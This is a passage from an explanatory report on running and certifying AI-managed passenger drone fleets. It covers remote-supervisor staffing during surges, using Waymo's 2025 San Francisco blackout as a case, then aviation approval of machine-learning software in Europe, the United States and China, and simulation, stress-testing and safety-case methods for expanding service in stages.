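The batteries last 25 minutes at most. The mass-landing calculation gives 15 minutes of usable energy, enough time for each supervisor to complete five requests. That leaves 500 aircraft without help. Sorting the queue by remaining charge would help the most urgent aircraft first, but it would not shorten the queue.

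Answering everyone within 15 minutes would take 120 supervisors, or 200 if each supervisor needed an extra minute to understand the situation. On an ordinary day, 120 supervisors would be busy about 8% of the time. They could do other work between emergencies, such as helping passengers, but they would need regular practice and would have to reach their desks within a minute or two.

Software can also combine requests. If the 600 aircraft were heading for 20 closed vertiports, each supervisor could approve one diversion plan for 30 aircraft. All the decisions might then take a few minutes, provided the alternate sites had enough free pads. But each supervisor would be less likely to notice that the plan was wrong for one of the 30 aircraft, and a mistaken approval would affect all 30.

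### Robotaxis in a blackout

Waymo's fleet went through a surge like this in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights in nearly a third of the city. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities commission, signals began failing around noon without causing the cars much trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

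Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area and made the almost 1,600 long stops. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, incorrectly gave the number of stops as the number of stalled cars. The total also includes stops for other reasons, such as traffic jams, so it overstates how many stops were caused by waiting for an agent. More than 96% of all the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 vehicles.

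The confirmation requests made sense as a precaution for a small fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced them early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, so even occasional requests created a backlog.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. He is probably right that Waymo managed the surge badly, but the rule that made the cars send requests was part of the software. Waymo's remedies address both problems. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests.

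There were also delays on the phone. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, much of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so cancelling new trips did not immediately end the need for help. California law now requires companies to connect emergency services to a person within 30 seconds. A drone operator would need separate staff to answer calls from passengers, controllers and emergency services, because an event that left hundreds of aircraft needing help would also lead people to phone.

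Some robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that agents may need to free such cars in a particular order. They can't do this well if they see each car as a separate case. The same problem would arise at a vertiport if an aircraft waiting for an answer occupied the pad that the next ten needed.

More remote staff would not have solved every later outage either. In a malfunction like Baidu's in Wuhan, they may be unable to help if the fault also affects their tools. They also could not have recharged the Waymo cars stranded on the Fourth of July.

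### What disclosed staffing can tell an operator

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The number who can do a particular task can be much smaller. For example, only Waymo's Event Response Team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

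With 70 agents working around the clock, Waymo has about 706,000 minutes of agent time a week, or at most 1.76 minutes for each of its more than 400,000 weekly rides. The example fleet's 3 minutes of supervisor time every 10 hours comes to 4.5 seconds per 15-minute trip. If its trips needed 1.76 minutes each, 235 supervisors would be busy at the peak instead of 10.

Waymo's agents are surely idle for part of their shifts, and drones don't encounter double-parked vans or cyclists. The need could therefore be much lower than 235, but an operator should not assume 4.5 seconds without measuring it. Robotaxi companies could help by publishing how often their cars request assistance and how long each response takes, but all seven that Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

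### More supervisors or less dependence on them

People can handle situations that nobody programmed for, such as a passenger who falls ill or a fire chief who phones to ask the operator to keep a street clear. Extra staff also leave someone free to take over an aircraft in trouble. San Francisco's transport agency wants robotaxi companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets, and a city could ask the same of a drone operator.

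Higher staffing may cost less than the industry's emphasis on ratios suggests. Suppose a supervisor works 220 shifts a year, with just under 7 hours at the desk per shift, as at May Mobility, and costs the operator $100,000 a year. For the example fleet's 10 million flight hours, one supervisor for every three drones would require about 2,200 employees and cost about $5.50 per 15-minute flight. Keeping 120 supervisors on duty whenever the fleet flies would require about 400 employees and cost about $1 per flight. These figures exclude offices, training and managers, and paying passengers would also have to cover the cost of empty flights.

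But hiring more people does not remove human error. The example fleet would make a million requests a year. If 1 in 100 concerned a danger that only the supervisor could prevent, and supervisors got 1 in 1,000 of those wrong, the fleet would have 10 accidents a year from this cause alone. Even very good supervisors could not reduce that to the target of one accident a decade. Supervisors also can't help an aircraft that has lost its command link.

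The aircraft should therefore be able to land safely if nobody answers. Each request needs a deadline and a default action that the aircraft takes if the deadline passes without an answer. That action has to end with the aircraft landing on a free pad. The software should send the request early enough for the supervisor to have a real choice, and the supervisor's screen should show the default action and the time remaining.

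An operator can test whether its fleet depends on supervisors for safety by simulating the busiest hour without any, then adding storms, closed vertiports and failed links. If any aircraft runs out of charge or collides, the fleet still depends on people and needs enough of them to handle the worst surge in requests. If every aircraft lands safely, the operator can set staffing by how long passengers and controllers should have to wait, and by any decisions the law reserves for a person. Supervisors would still be worth having because a simulation can't include every emergency. Once the service opens, the operator should count the requests that go unanswered by their deadline, because a rising number would show that the fleet was outgrowing its staff before a large surge did.

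## Getting the aircraft and the fleet software approved

Before an operator can sell flights, authorities must separately approve the aircraft, the factory, the company, the crew, the landing sites and the airspace service. This process developed around aircraft with pilots, who coordinate these parts of the operation on every flight. In a passenger-drone fleet, the AI fleet manager would do much of that coordination, and no existing approval clearly covers it.

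### The approvals in order

The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. It agrees with the authority on a certification basis, the list of requirements that apply, and then on how to show that the aircraft meets each one. If the ordinary rules don't fit, the authority writes special conditions. The manufacturer then shows that the aircraft meets the requirements through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. A production certificate confirms that the factory can build copies that match the design, and each finished aircraft gets its own airworthiness certificate.

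The company that flies the aircraft needs an operator certificate. Inspectors review its manuals, maintenance, managers, training and emergency procedures. Remote crew need a licence or approved training. Approval of a vertiport depends mostly on physical features, such as the size of the pads, nearby obstacles and fire protection, and local planning authorities may have as much influence as the aviation regulator. The traffic management service needs approval as an organisation that supplies safety information to others.

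| Approval | What the authority examines | Does it cover the fleet manager? |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The aircraft's design, including its flight-control software | Only if the manufacturer makes it part of the certified system |
| Production certificate | Whether copies match the design | No |
| Operator certificate | The company's procedures, staff and maintenance | As a tool the company uses, in as much depth as the inspectors choose |
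| Remote crew | Knowledge and training | Only how staff use it |
| Vertiport | Pads, obstacles, fire protection | At most the messages that open and close pads |
| Traffic management service | Deconfliction and other shared services | Only the flight plans it submits |

The operator certificate comes closest to covering the fleet software. Airlines already use software to plan flights, but under US airline rules a dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for each plan, whichever program produced it. The regulator can therefore concentrate on people and procedures. But the example fleet starts 8,000 flights an hour at its peak. If 20 supervisors had to approve them all, each would have 9 seconds per flight. Nobody would check most plans, so inspecting the staff would reveal little about the quality of the decisions.

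Splitting responsibility between authorities could also leave the fleet-management software unexamined. EASA's *SORA AMC GM to Part UAS Issue 1 Amendment 3* explains that, for European drone flights in the medium-risk "specific" category, EASA verifies the design while a national authority assesses the operator's safety case. Fleet-management software affects both the aircraft and the operation, so under a similar split for passenger flights, each authority could reasonably assume that the other had examined it.

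In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under the same principle, an organisation that relies on the output without such a check should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For a fleet, a short program could reject every plan that double-books a pad or leaves a drone with too little charge. That program would need a high assurance level, but the complicated software that makes the plans might need a much lower one.

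The checker can reject only the faults its developers listed, though. Unless its rules limit the number of aircraft in the air, it might pass 2,000 flights that are each valid but together leave too few free pads when a storm arrives. An authority should name the checker and its rules in the operator's certificate, so that the company can't change them without approval.

### Why a trained model does not fit ordinary software assurance

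Aviation companies mostly develop airborne software under a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. Suppose one requirement is that a drone must slow down when an aircraft with priority is within 500 metres. Engineers turn this into more detailed requirements and then into code. A reviewer can find the line that compares a distance with 500 and trace it back to the requirement. If a line doesn't trace to any requirement, the engineers must remove or justify it. They also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run.

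The code for a neural network that does the same job only multiplies and adds long lists of numbers. A few test inputs would run every line without revealing much about when the aircraft slows down. The number 500 need not appear anywhere, because the behaviour comes from the network's thousands of parameters. Training adjusts them together, so an engineer can't point to the one that implements the requirement, and retraining to correct one mistake can change the behaviour in other situations.

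People design conventional software so that other people can understand and audit it, but a machine produces the detailed design of a trained model, and nobody can trace that design directly to the system's purpose. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, reviewed this mismatch in SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and later summarized it in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA.

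Some tasks have no complete requirement to trace the software to. Nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what a landing pad looks like in rain at dusk, which is why developers train a recogniser instead.

EASA's answer is learning assurance, which it developed in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The evidence shifts from the code to the data and the training process. For the pad recogniser, the developer would list the heights, light levels, weather and pad markings it must handle. The developer would then show that the training images cover them, test the recogniser on images not used in training, and measure how often it fails. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the newest version of EASA's guidance, describes the declared conditions as a substitute for traceability. An engineer can't show which rule produced an output, but can show that the aircraft was in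 conditions the developer had tested the model for.

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the recogniser misses fewer than 1 pad in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent test images without a miss. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a billion would take about 3 billion. Learning assurance can support a claim that a model is good, but the developer needs something else as well for a function that must almost never fail.

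### The draft standard and its ceiling

SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation. SAE calls the result ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It covers ground systems for air traffic management and airborne equipment, whether or not the aircraft has a pilot on board.

In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE described the seventh draft of their machine-learning standard. Engineers begin with an ordinary functional hazard assessment. If it assigns anything stricter than level C, or the equivalent for ground systems, they can't use the standard. Otherwise they draw a boundary around the model and the data processing it needs, and treat everything inside as a single component with its own requirements for performance and data quality. The developer trains the model offline using supervised learning, in which it learns from examples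 with known correct answers, and then freezes it. From then on, the model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or not.

Level C normally applies when the worst effect of a failure is major, for example a significant reduction in safety margins. A large reduction would count as hazardous and require level B. The committee described the ceiling as a precaution against the uncertainty of a new technology. It also left information security and human factors out of the first issue.

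The first SAE ballot on ED-324 ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, the committee planned to publish in June 2026, but at the end of October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. The limits could change before publication, but reinforcement learning will almost certainly stay out of the first issue, because EUROCAE plans a separate report for June 2027 on what the standard would need in order to cover it. Reports on human factors and security are due at the end of 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* describes ED-324 as the first international standard of its kind, so a developer that can't use it has no obvious alternative.

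### What the ceiling rules out

The draft standard ED-324 does not cover a learned controller whose failure alone could crash an air taxi, because it goes no higher than assurance level C. EASA requires level A for such a controller on flights over a city, and the FAA's less strict 2024 draft for powered-lift aircraft would still require level B.

The learned separation policies tested over Dallas and Austin are out of scope at any level because they came from reinforcement learning. A fleet manager that keeps learning from each day's traffic is also out of scope. The ACAS Xu networks fit the method better. Researchers used supervised learning to train them to reproduce a table of correct answers, and engineers can check the networks against that table. A developer could similarly use supervised learning to train a second network to copy a reinforcement-learned policy. That would satisfy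 the draft's wording, but the copied answers would be no better justified than the originals.

ARP4754, the general guideline for developing aircraft systems, offers a more respectable way to stay within the limit. Engineers can lower the assurance level of one part if an independent part prevents the catastrophe. If a monitor and backup meet level A, the learned controller beside them needs only level C, provided that its failure alone would have no worse than a major effect. This arrangement matches the runtime-assurance design.

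That argument could fail in a fleet for two reasons. First, the monitor is not independent if it reads the same faulty sensor as the controller. Second, engineers normally judge a failure by its effect on one aircraft, where a switch to the backup might mean only a diversion. If the same fault switches 2,000 aircraft to their backups together and there are too few landing pads, the effect is catastrophic even though every backup works. A developer who claims level C for a learned controller should have to show that the city can handle that many diversions at once.

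For a particular project, regulators can accept evidence other than compliance with an industry standard, and in Europe they have begun to do so.

### Europe: general AI rules, with the links to aviation unfinished

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, affects aircraft mainly indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation law. When the European Commission writes rules on AI safety components in aircraft, air traffic management or drones, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. The drone provisions cover operation as well as design, so they could apply to an AI system that manages a fleet.

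EASA has to turn this into usable aviation rules. Its terms of reference set out a three-part plan: a general framework for trustworthy AI, guidance on how to comply with it, and changes to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA proposed the framework in November 2025 in Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, and expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA on the main limits in its proposal for AI systems. The proposal classifies a system by how much authority it has and adjusts the required assurance according to safety impact. At first, EASA would limit how critical an AI system may be. It would not allow learning in service, so a developer would have to train each update offline and introduce it through a documented change. Operators would have to define performance indicators and watch for deviations, which suits a large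 fleet because 5,000 aircraft produce a lot of data on how a model behaves in service.

The general framework does not by itself specify which existing certificate must cover a drone operator's AI. EASA told Halldale that a second proposal would do so, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that it would come in 2026. EASA did not include the second proposal when it listed its recent AI work for the Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026.

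In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (programs that draw conclusions from stated facts and rules) (EASA, 2026). It also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. The paper sets out EASA's thinking and is not binding.

EASA divides advanced automation (Level 3) into two categories. At Level 3A, a remote person can step in when the system alerts them, and at Level 3B nobody is involved. A passenger drone with a learned controller and a supervisor on the ground would probably be Level 3A. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects 3B in 2050. These dates are forecasts, not legal limits.

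The levels apply only to AI, so they don't cover every pilotless aircraft. An aircraft that follows preset logic, which is how EHang describes the EH216-S's fail-safe system, may contain no AI as EASA defines it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that EASA separates hand-written, fully traceable rules from a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences. Answer set programming, one of the timetable methods compared earlier, seems to fall in the second group. Two fleet managers could therefore produce the same timetable but face different regulations, if one used hand-written rules and the other used answer set programming.

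According to the same post, the concept paper would allow an AI system's assurance level to be lowered by one if the system makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. A function at level B might drop to C, the draft standard's upper limit, but a flight controller at level A would not benefit. It is unclear whether EASA would let a developer combine this reduction with the draft standard.

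The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to this direction. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. Taken literally, its position would exclude any learned controller on an aircraft without a pilot. The association has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but it is right to worry that a model outside its tested conditions may give a confident wrong answer without any warning to the user.

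Developers don't have to wait for the final rules. EASA reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. However, a competitor can't easily know in advance what EASA will require of it.

The EU has had airspace rules since 2023 for U-space, its name for zones where certified companies supply traffic services to drones. A provider must identify the drones, warn of restricted areas, authorise flights and share traffic information. It gives priority to special operations such as emergency flights and otherwise handles requests in the order they arrive. Each member state decides whether providers must also check that drones follow their plans. The provider checks a submitted plan for conflicts but does not assess whether the fleet manager chose a sensible one.

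A larger gap is that EASA's opinion on new aircraft proposed airworthiness rules for certified drones but operating rules only for manned air taxis. EASA has published a concept for regulating the highest-risk drone flights, including those over cities. Until it becomes law, a company could in principle certify a passenger drone in Europe and still have no standard way to get approval to carry paying passengers.

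### The United States: two sets of rules with a gap between them

The FAA treats powered-lift aircraft as a special class and sets a certification basis for each design. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* states that the agency has finished updating its regulations to allow powered-lift aircraft to operate. Much of that update covers pilot qualifications, so it is little help to Wisk, whose aircraft has no pilot.

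The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Each version of a learned AI can go through assurance once, but learning AI would need some form of continuous assurance, which nobody has worked out. The FAA wants to start with low-risk uses, gain experience and build on industry standards, so delays to ARP6983 matter in the United States too. The roadmap does not list the tests an applicant must pass. In June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* still described uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

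The proposed Part 108 rules for flights beyond visual line of sight come closer to covering fleet operation. Small fleets of lighter drones would need a permit. According to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, operators with heavier or faster aircraft or larger fleets would need a more demanding certificate, and the FAA would decide case by case whether one person may fly several drones. Flights over more people would face tighter restrictions. Certificated operators would also need a training programme, and flights would normally stay below 400 feet, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025).

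Part 108 is for parcels, inspections and farming, not passengers. Wisk's aircraft therefore fits neither the operating rules written for aircraft with a pilot nor the drone rules written for aircraft with no one on board. Outside the federal pilot programme for early air-taxi flights, it would need exemptions or a new rule.

Of the rules in the three jurisdictions, a companion proposal, Part 146, comes closest to direct approval of fleet software. It covers automated data service providers, the companies that supply strategic deconfliction and check that drones follow their plans. They would need FAA certification and a separate authorisation for each service, with stricter requirements for riskier services, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. An operator could also supply these services to itself, in which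 case the FAA would examine that part of its software. The named services don't include assigning aircraft, charging them or choosing spare pads, although these affect whether a drone can land after a closure.

Part 108 would also change which aircraft must give way. In its January 2026 notice, the FAA explains that drones would generally have priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that drones would lose that priority near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A city fleet would fly mostly in places like these, so it would have to show that its aircraft can detect and avoid helicopters that don't broadcast their position.

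The FAA had not issued the final rule by December 3, 2026, four days before its legal deadline. An executive order had set an earlier target of February 1, and the White House had been reviewing the rule since July 10. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the delay to a government shutdown and a reopened consultation on location-tracking and detection technology. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Transportation Department, said officials had not wanted to tie the rule to equipment that might soon be obsolete. He also expected the final text to be close to the proposal, so it is unlikely to include a route to approval for passenger drones.

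### China: every certificate, but no public tickets

The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) had no airworthiness rules for a pilotless passenger aircraft when EHang applied, so it wrote special conditions for the EH216-S and adopted them in February 2022. They cover the data link and ground control station as well as the structure, propulsion and flight performance. Including the ground equipment is sensible because it does part of a pilot's job, but this does not amount to approving software that could manage thousands of aircraft.

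The type certificate followed in October 2023, the first airworthiness certificate that December and the production certificate in April 2024. In March 2025, the CAAC gave operator certificates to EHang General Aviation and Heyi Aviation. EHang was the first electric air taxi company in China to obtain all four kinds of certificate, according to 吴.

The CAAC did not issue training requirements for remote pilots of large civil drones until May 2026, when the two operators had been making trial flights for more than a year. EHang reported that its preparations had contributed to the requirements and that its training programme was ready but still needed the CAAC's approval. A regulator has good reason to learn from the only company with experience, but it also needs independent advice on what that company might have overlooked.

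EHang intended to start selling tickets in 2026. In March, its managers announced an introductory price of 299 yuan for sightseeing flights, which would start with 6 to 10 aircraft, according to Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội*. By June, the Hefei site had four aircraft and a working booking system and was waiting for a final approval. The light-sport aircraft accident happened late that month. EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, blamed the accident for the delay but told investors that it had no direct connection with EHang's aircraft.

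The accident can't explain the whole delay, because the operators had already held their certificates for 15 months when it happened. Two or three weeks before the accident, EHang said the operators were still working with the CAAC to meet additional operational and safety requirements. In August, the company's finance chief, Conor Yang, gave a broader reason, saying that the rules and supporting arrangements for passenger flights were still incomplete. EHang had confirmed its 2026 revenue forecast of 600 million yuan on June 9, but withdrew it on August 25 without issuing a new one.

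All of these explanations come from the company, but they show that a full set of certificates does not oblige the CAAC to allow public sales. 吴 reported that Hu described certification as only an admission ticket. This final approval lets the CAAC respond to new information, but without published criteria, neither EHang nor the public can tell what evidence is missing.

The special conditions don't carry over to the next model. For the VT35, a longer-range aircraft with a wing, EHang was still discussing special conditions and safety objectives with the CAAC in June 2026.

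### What each authority accepts as evidence

| Question | Europe | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the authority judge the aircraft? | Special condition for vertical take-off aircraft | A certification basis for each design | Special conditions for the EH216-S |
| What evidence supports learned software? | Proposed: data records, separate tests and monitoring, with low criticality at first | Case by case, starting with low-risk uses | The EH216-S is a weak test, since EHang describes preset logic |
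| Who examines fleet software? | Traffic services need a certificate; the fleet manager has no clear place | Proposed authorisation for each traffic service | The operator certificates were for small trial fleets |
| What does flight experience count for? | It supports other evidence | At least 300 hours as a baseline for function and reliability | More than 3,000 trial flights had not opened ticket sales |
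| Can the public buy a pilotless flight? | No operating rules | No operating rules | Awaiting final approval |

China is ahead on approving the aircraft because the CAAC was willing to write requirements for a single design and let it fly in narrow conditions. Europe has gone furthest in describing what evidence should support a learned system, but it does not require most of that evidence for certification. The American proposals come closest to approving traffic software separately. An operator of the example fleet would need all three kinds of work, and no authority has finished more than one.

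EHang is now testing how much regulators in other countries will rely on evidence from its Chinese certification. In August, EHang (2026) announced a Global Fast Track Program that starts from its Chinese certificates and aims to cut approval abroad from years to months. The company and the local authority agree on a process and prepare a restricted site, the aircraft makes validation flights, and commercial service follows. Sri Lanka joined first, with a target of limited commercial flights within four months, or by about December 19, 2026, if the aircraft and operation pass the required assessments. Vietnam joined second with a more cautious plan for Hanoi, which includes a traffic management trial and an operations centre but leaves a commercial model for later study.

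Relying on a foreign type certificate is normal in aviation and avoids repeating structural tests that would give the same result anywhere. But the programme's case also rests on "commercial operating experience in China", and members of the public there still could not buy tickets. Heat, wind, mobile coverage and rescue services also differ between countries. An authority outside China should ask for the test data and failure analyses that supported the certificates, and for incident records from the trial flights.

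EASA's suggested questions for applicants would be useful here, including what the system should not do, whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions, and which documents the authority can inspect itself. For fleets, EASA should add a question about fleet size. The proposed Part 108 already treats a larger fleet as a reason for a stricter certificate, and an approval based on four aircraft in a park provides very little evidence about software that has to find landing pads for 2,000.

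## Testing, opening service in stages and monitoring it

Even with a fleet of 5,000 aircraft, it would take centuries to show from flight experience alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, and a new service starts with only a handful of aircraft. Its operator therefore has to look for rare failures in simulation, then add aircraft gradually and check at each step whether the simulation was right.

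### Simulating how aircraft meet

Tests of collision avoidance start from an encounter model, which gives the probability of each way two aircraft might approach each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the models behind ACAS X. Researchers took nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters, and fitted statistical networks to the aircraft's starting positions and subsequent movements. The simulator draws a starting situation at random and moves both aircraft forward step by step.

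Nobody has radar tracks of a city full of passenger drones, and modellers may have to rely on expert knowledge for new types of aircraft. In a fleet, encounters between aircraft also depend on the operator's own scheduler and separation software, so updating either can make the encounter model outdated. Simulating the whole city's traffic and collecting the encounters that arise would be better.

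Engineers usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1 in 10 of these would be an actual collision. But 500 feet is 152 metres, so two drones flying normally side by side in lanes 150 metres apart would meet this definition. A fleet needs a smaller limit and a new estimate of how often crossing it ends in a collision.

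### A small importance-sampling example

Suppose that a near-collision happens only when a sensor misses the other aircraft and a gust spoils the backup manoeuvre, and that each of these failures happens in 1 encounter in 1,000. If the two are independent, the chance of a near-collision is one in a million per encounter. Estimating that probability with a typical error of 5 or 6% would take about 333 million ordinary simulation runs.

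Importance sampling makes the rare events common and then corrects for the change. Engineers could give the missed detection and the gust a probability of 1/2 each, so that about 250 of 1,000 runs end in a near-collision. Each of these then counts for much less than one:

weight = (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2) × (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2) = 4/1,000,000

estimated chance = 250 × 4/1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1/1,000,000

These 1,000 runs give as precise an estimate as the 333 million ordinary ones, but the estimate can still be far off if the model is wrong. For example, if gusts also shake the sensor so that it misses 1 aircraft in 10 during a gust, the true chance is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the estimate.

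Engineers can also make the wrong events more frequent in the simulation. If the altered simulation seldom produces the events that lead to most near-collisions, the estimate may look precise but be far too low. The cross-entropy method reduces this problem by adjusting the altered probabilities over several rounds of simulation.

### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X. A search program chose the random disturbances in each simulated encounter, such as a pilot's turns and climbs, and learned from the score:

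score = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + (a bonus for a near-collision, or minus the closest distance if there was none)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first disturbance, p₂ that of the second, and so on. The distance term guides the search towards a near-collision, and the logarithms favour likely sequences of disturbances that lead to it. A sequence that needs a 1-in-10 gust and a 1-in-20 delay therefore ranks above one that needs a 1-in-10,000 sensor fault.

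The search found near-collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. The program was deliberately looking for failures and most of the paths were extremely unlikely, so these figures are not accident rates. One flaw appeared only with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates climbs and descents between pairs of aircraft, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then held the same vertical rate and closed in on each other. The developers already knew of the problem, but it is a good reason to test passenger drones in groups.

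Adaptive stress testing needs only control of the simulator's random numbers, so a regulator could use it on software whose code a company keeps secret. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied it to software that predicts an aircraft's path. The method found more failures than the comparison methods did, and the failures were more likely to occur. To test an AI fleet manager, the method could choose when landing pads close, when the wind changes and which messages arrive late, then score each result by how many aircraft have no pad within reach.

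A search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe, because the search program may have missed some.

### Checking the simulator

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues left sensor noise out of their ACAS X simulations and assumed that pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay. They also left out the early traffic alerts that would have made some sudden manoeuvres less likely. A simulator can therefore overstate the software's safety in some respects and understate it in others, so engineers have to compare its results with real flights.

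The developers of ACAS Xa, the airliner version, flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct their simulation tools, according to Katz and colleagues. They then flew the system in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months, which showed that it needed further changes.

There is a little evidence on denser drone traffic. In *Developing Fundamental Diagrams for Urban Air Mobility Traffic Based on Physical Experiments*, Zhou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) simulated two to eight drones crossing paths, then flew the same patterns indoors with real drones about 10 centimetres wide. In all twelve set-ups compared, the maximum traffic flow was 1% to 27% lower with real drones than in simulation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that delays, limited control and airflow between the drones are likely causes. The gap may differ in size for passenger aircraft, but an operator that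 scheduled flights up to a simulated maximum would risk overloading the real airspace.

Beyond a critical density, adding drones reduced the flow. In the best-fitting traffic model, doubling the density from that point cuts the flow by about a quarter. Aircraft would then spend longer in the air while more of them were trying to land.

An operator can test its simulator by recording the simulator's predictions before each expansion and comparing them with the results. Suppose the simulator predicts 20 diversions in the next 10,000 flights and there are 40. If 20 were the correct expected number, the chance of 40 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000, so the operator should find the error before using the simulator to justify a larger fleet.

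### A safety case for growing from 50 to 500 aircraft

A safety case uses these results to argue that a service is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is the data behind it, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A useful safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat each claim.

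Suppose an operator has 50 aircraft, with up to 20 airborne at once, and wants to fly 500 in the same airspace, with up to 200 airborne. Its main claim is that the larger service will stay within the city's accident limit. It argues that the aircraft will be no less reliable, and that a simulator that correctly predicted how the small service would perform predicts acceptable risks for the large one.

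| Claim | Evidence from 50 aircraft | Doubt that could defeat it | Is the evidence valid for 500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each aircraft rarely fails | Maintenance and flight records | Busier aircraft may wear out faster | Mostly, for the same design and use |
| Aircraft stay apart | Losses of separation per flight hour | Avoiding one aircraft may create a conflict with another | No |
| Every aircraft can reach a free pad | Closure drills and diversion records | One storm may close several vertiports | No |
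| Aircraft land safely if no supervisor answers | Drills with unanswered requests | Many may choose the same default pad | Only for one aircraft at a time |
| The command link can carry the traffic | Measured delays and dropouts | The network may slow down under load | No |

When the number of aircraft in the air grows from 20 to 200, the number of pairs grows from 190 to 19,900, or about 105 times. If nothing else changes, each aircraft meets ten times as many others per hour, so a service with one loss of separation per 10,000 flight hours would then have one per 1,000. The fleet would also fly ten times as many hours, so the yearly total would rise from 10 to 1,000.

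The weakest part of this case is the jump to a density that nobody has flown. The operator could pause at 100 and 200 aircraft and compare the results with its predictions each time. Spreading the 500 aircraft over ten times the area would keep more of the old evidence valid, but the new districts would have different winds, obstacles and mobile coverage.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues warn that a safety case can also go out of date when a supplier changes an AI model and the operator has no control over the change. They propose linking the safety case's claims to live measurements and keeping a record of every version. Their example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so the proposal still needs a trial in aviation. A fleet operator should at least keep every model it buys at a fixed version and treat a supplier's update as a change to the safety case.

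### Opening in stages

Cargo flights let an operator find common faults without endangering passengers, although people on the ground are still at risk. Fixed routes are easier to check than free routing, and they may reduce congestion. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, drone traffic between fixed stations tended to be less congested than traffic between random points, though not in every set-up.

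The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo on one fixed route, 10 aircraft | The regulator approves the flights, and crews have tested every emergency landing site | An aircraft loses control or lands outside a planned site |
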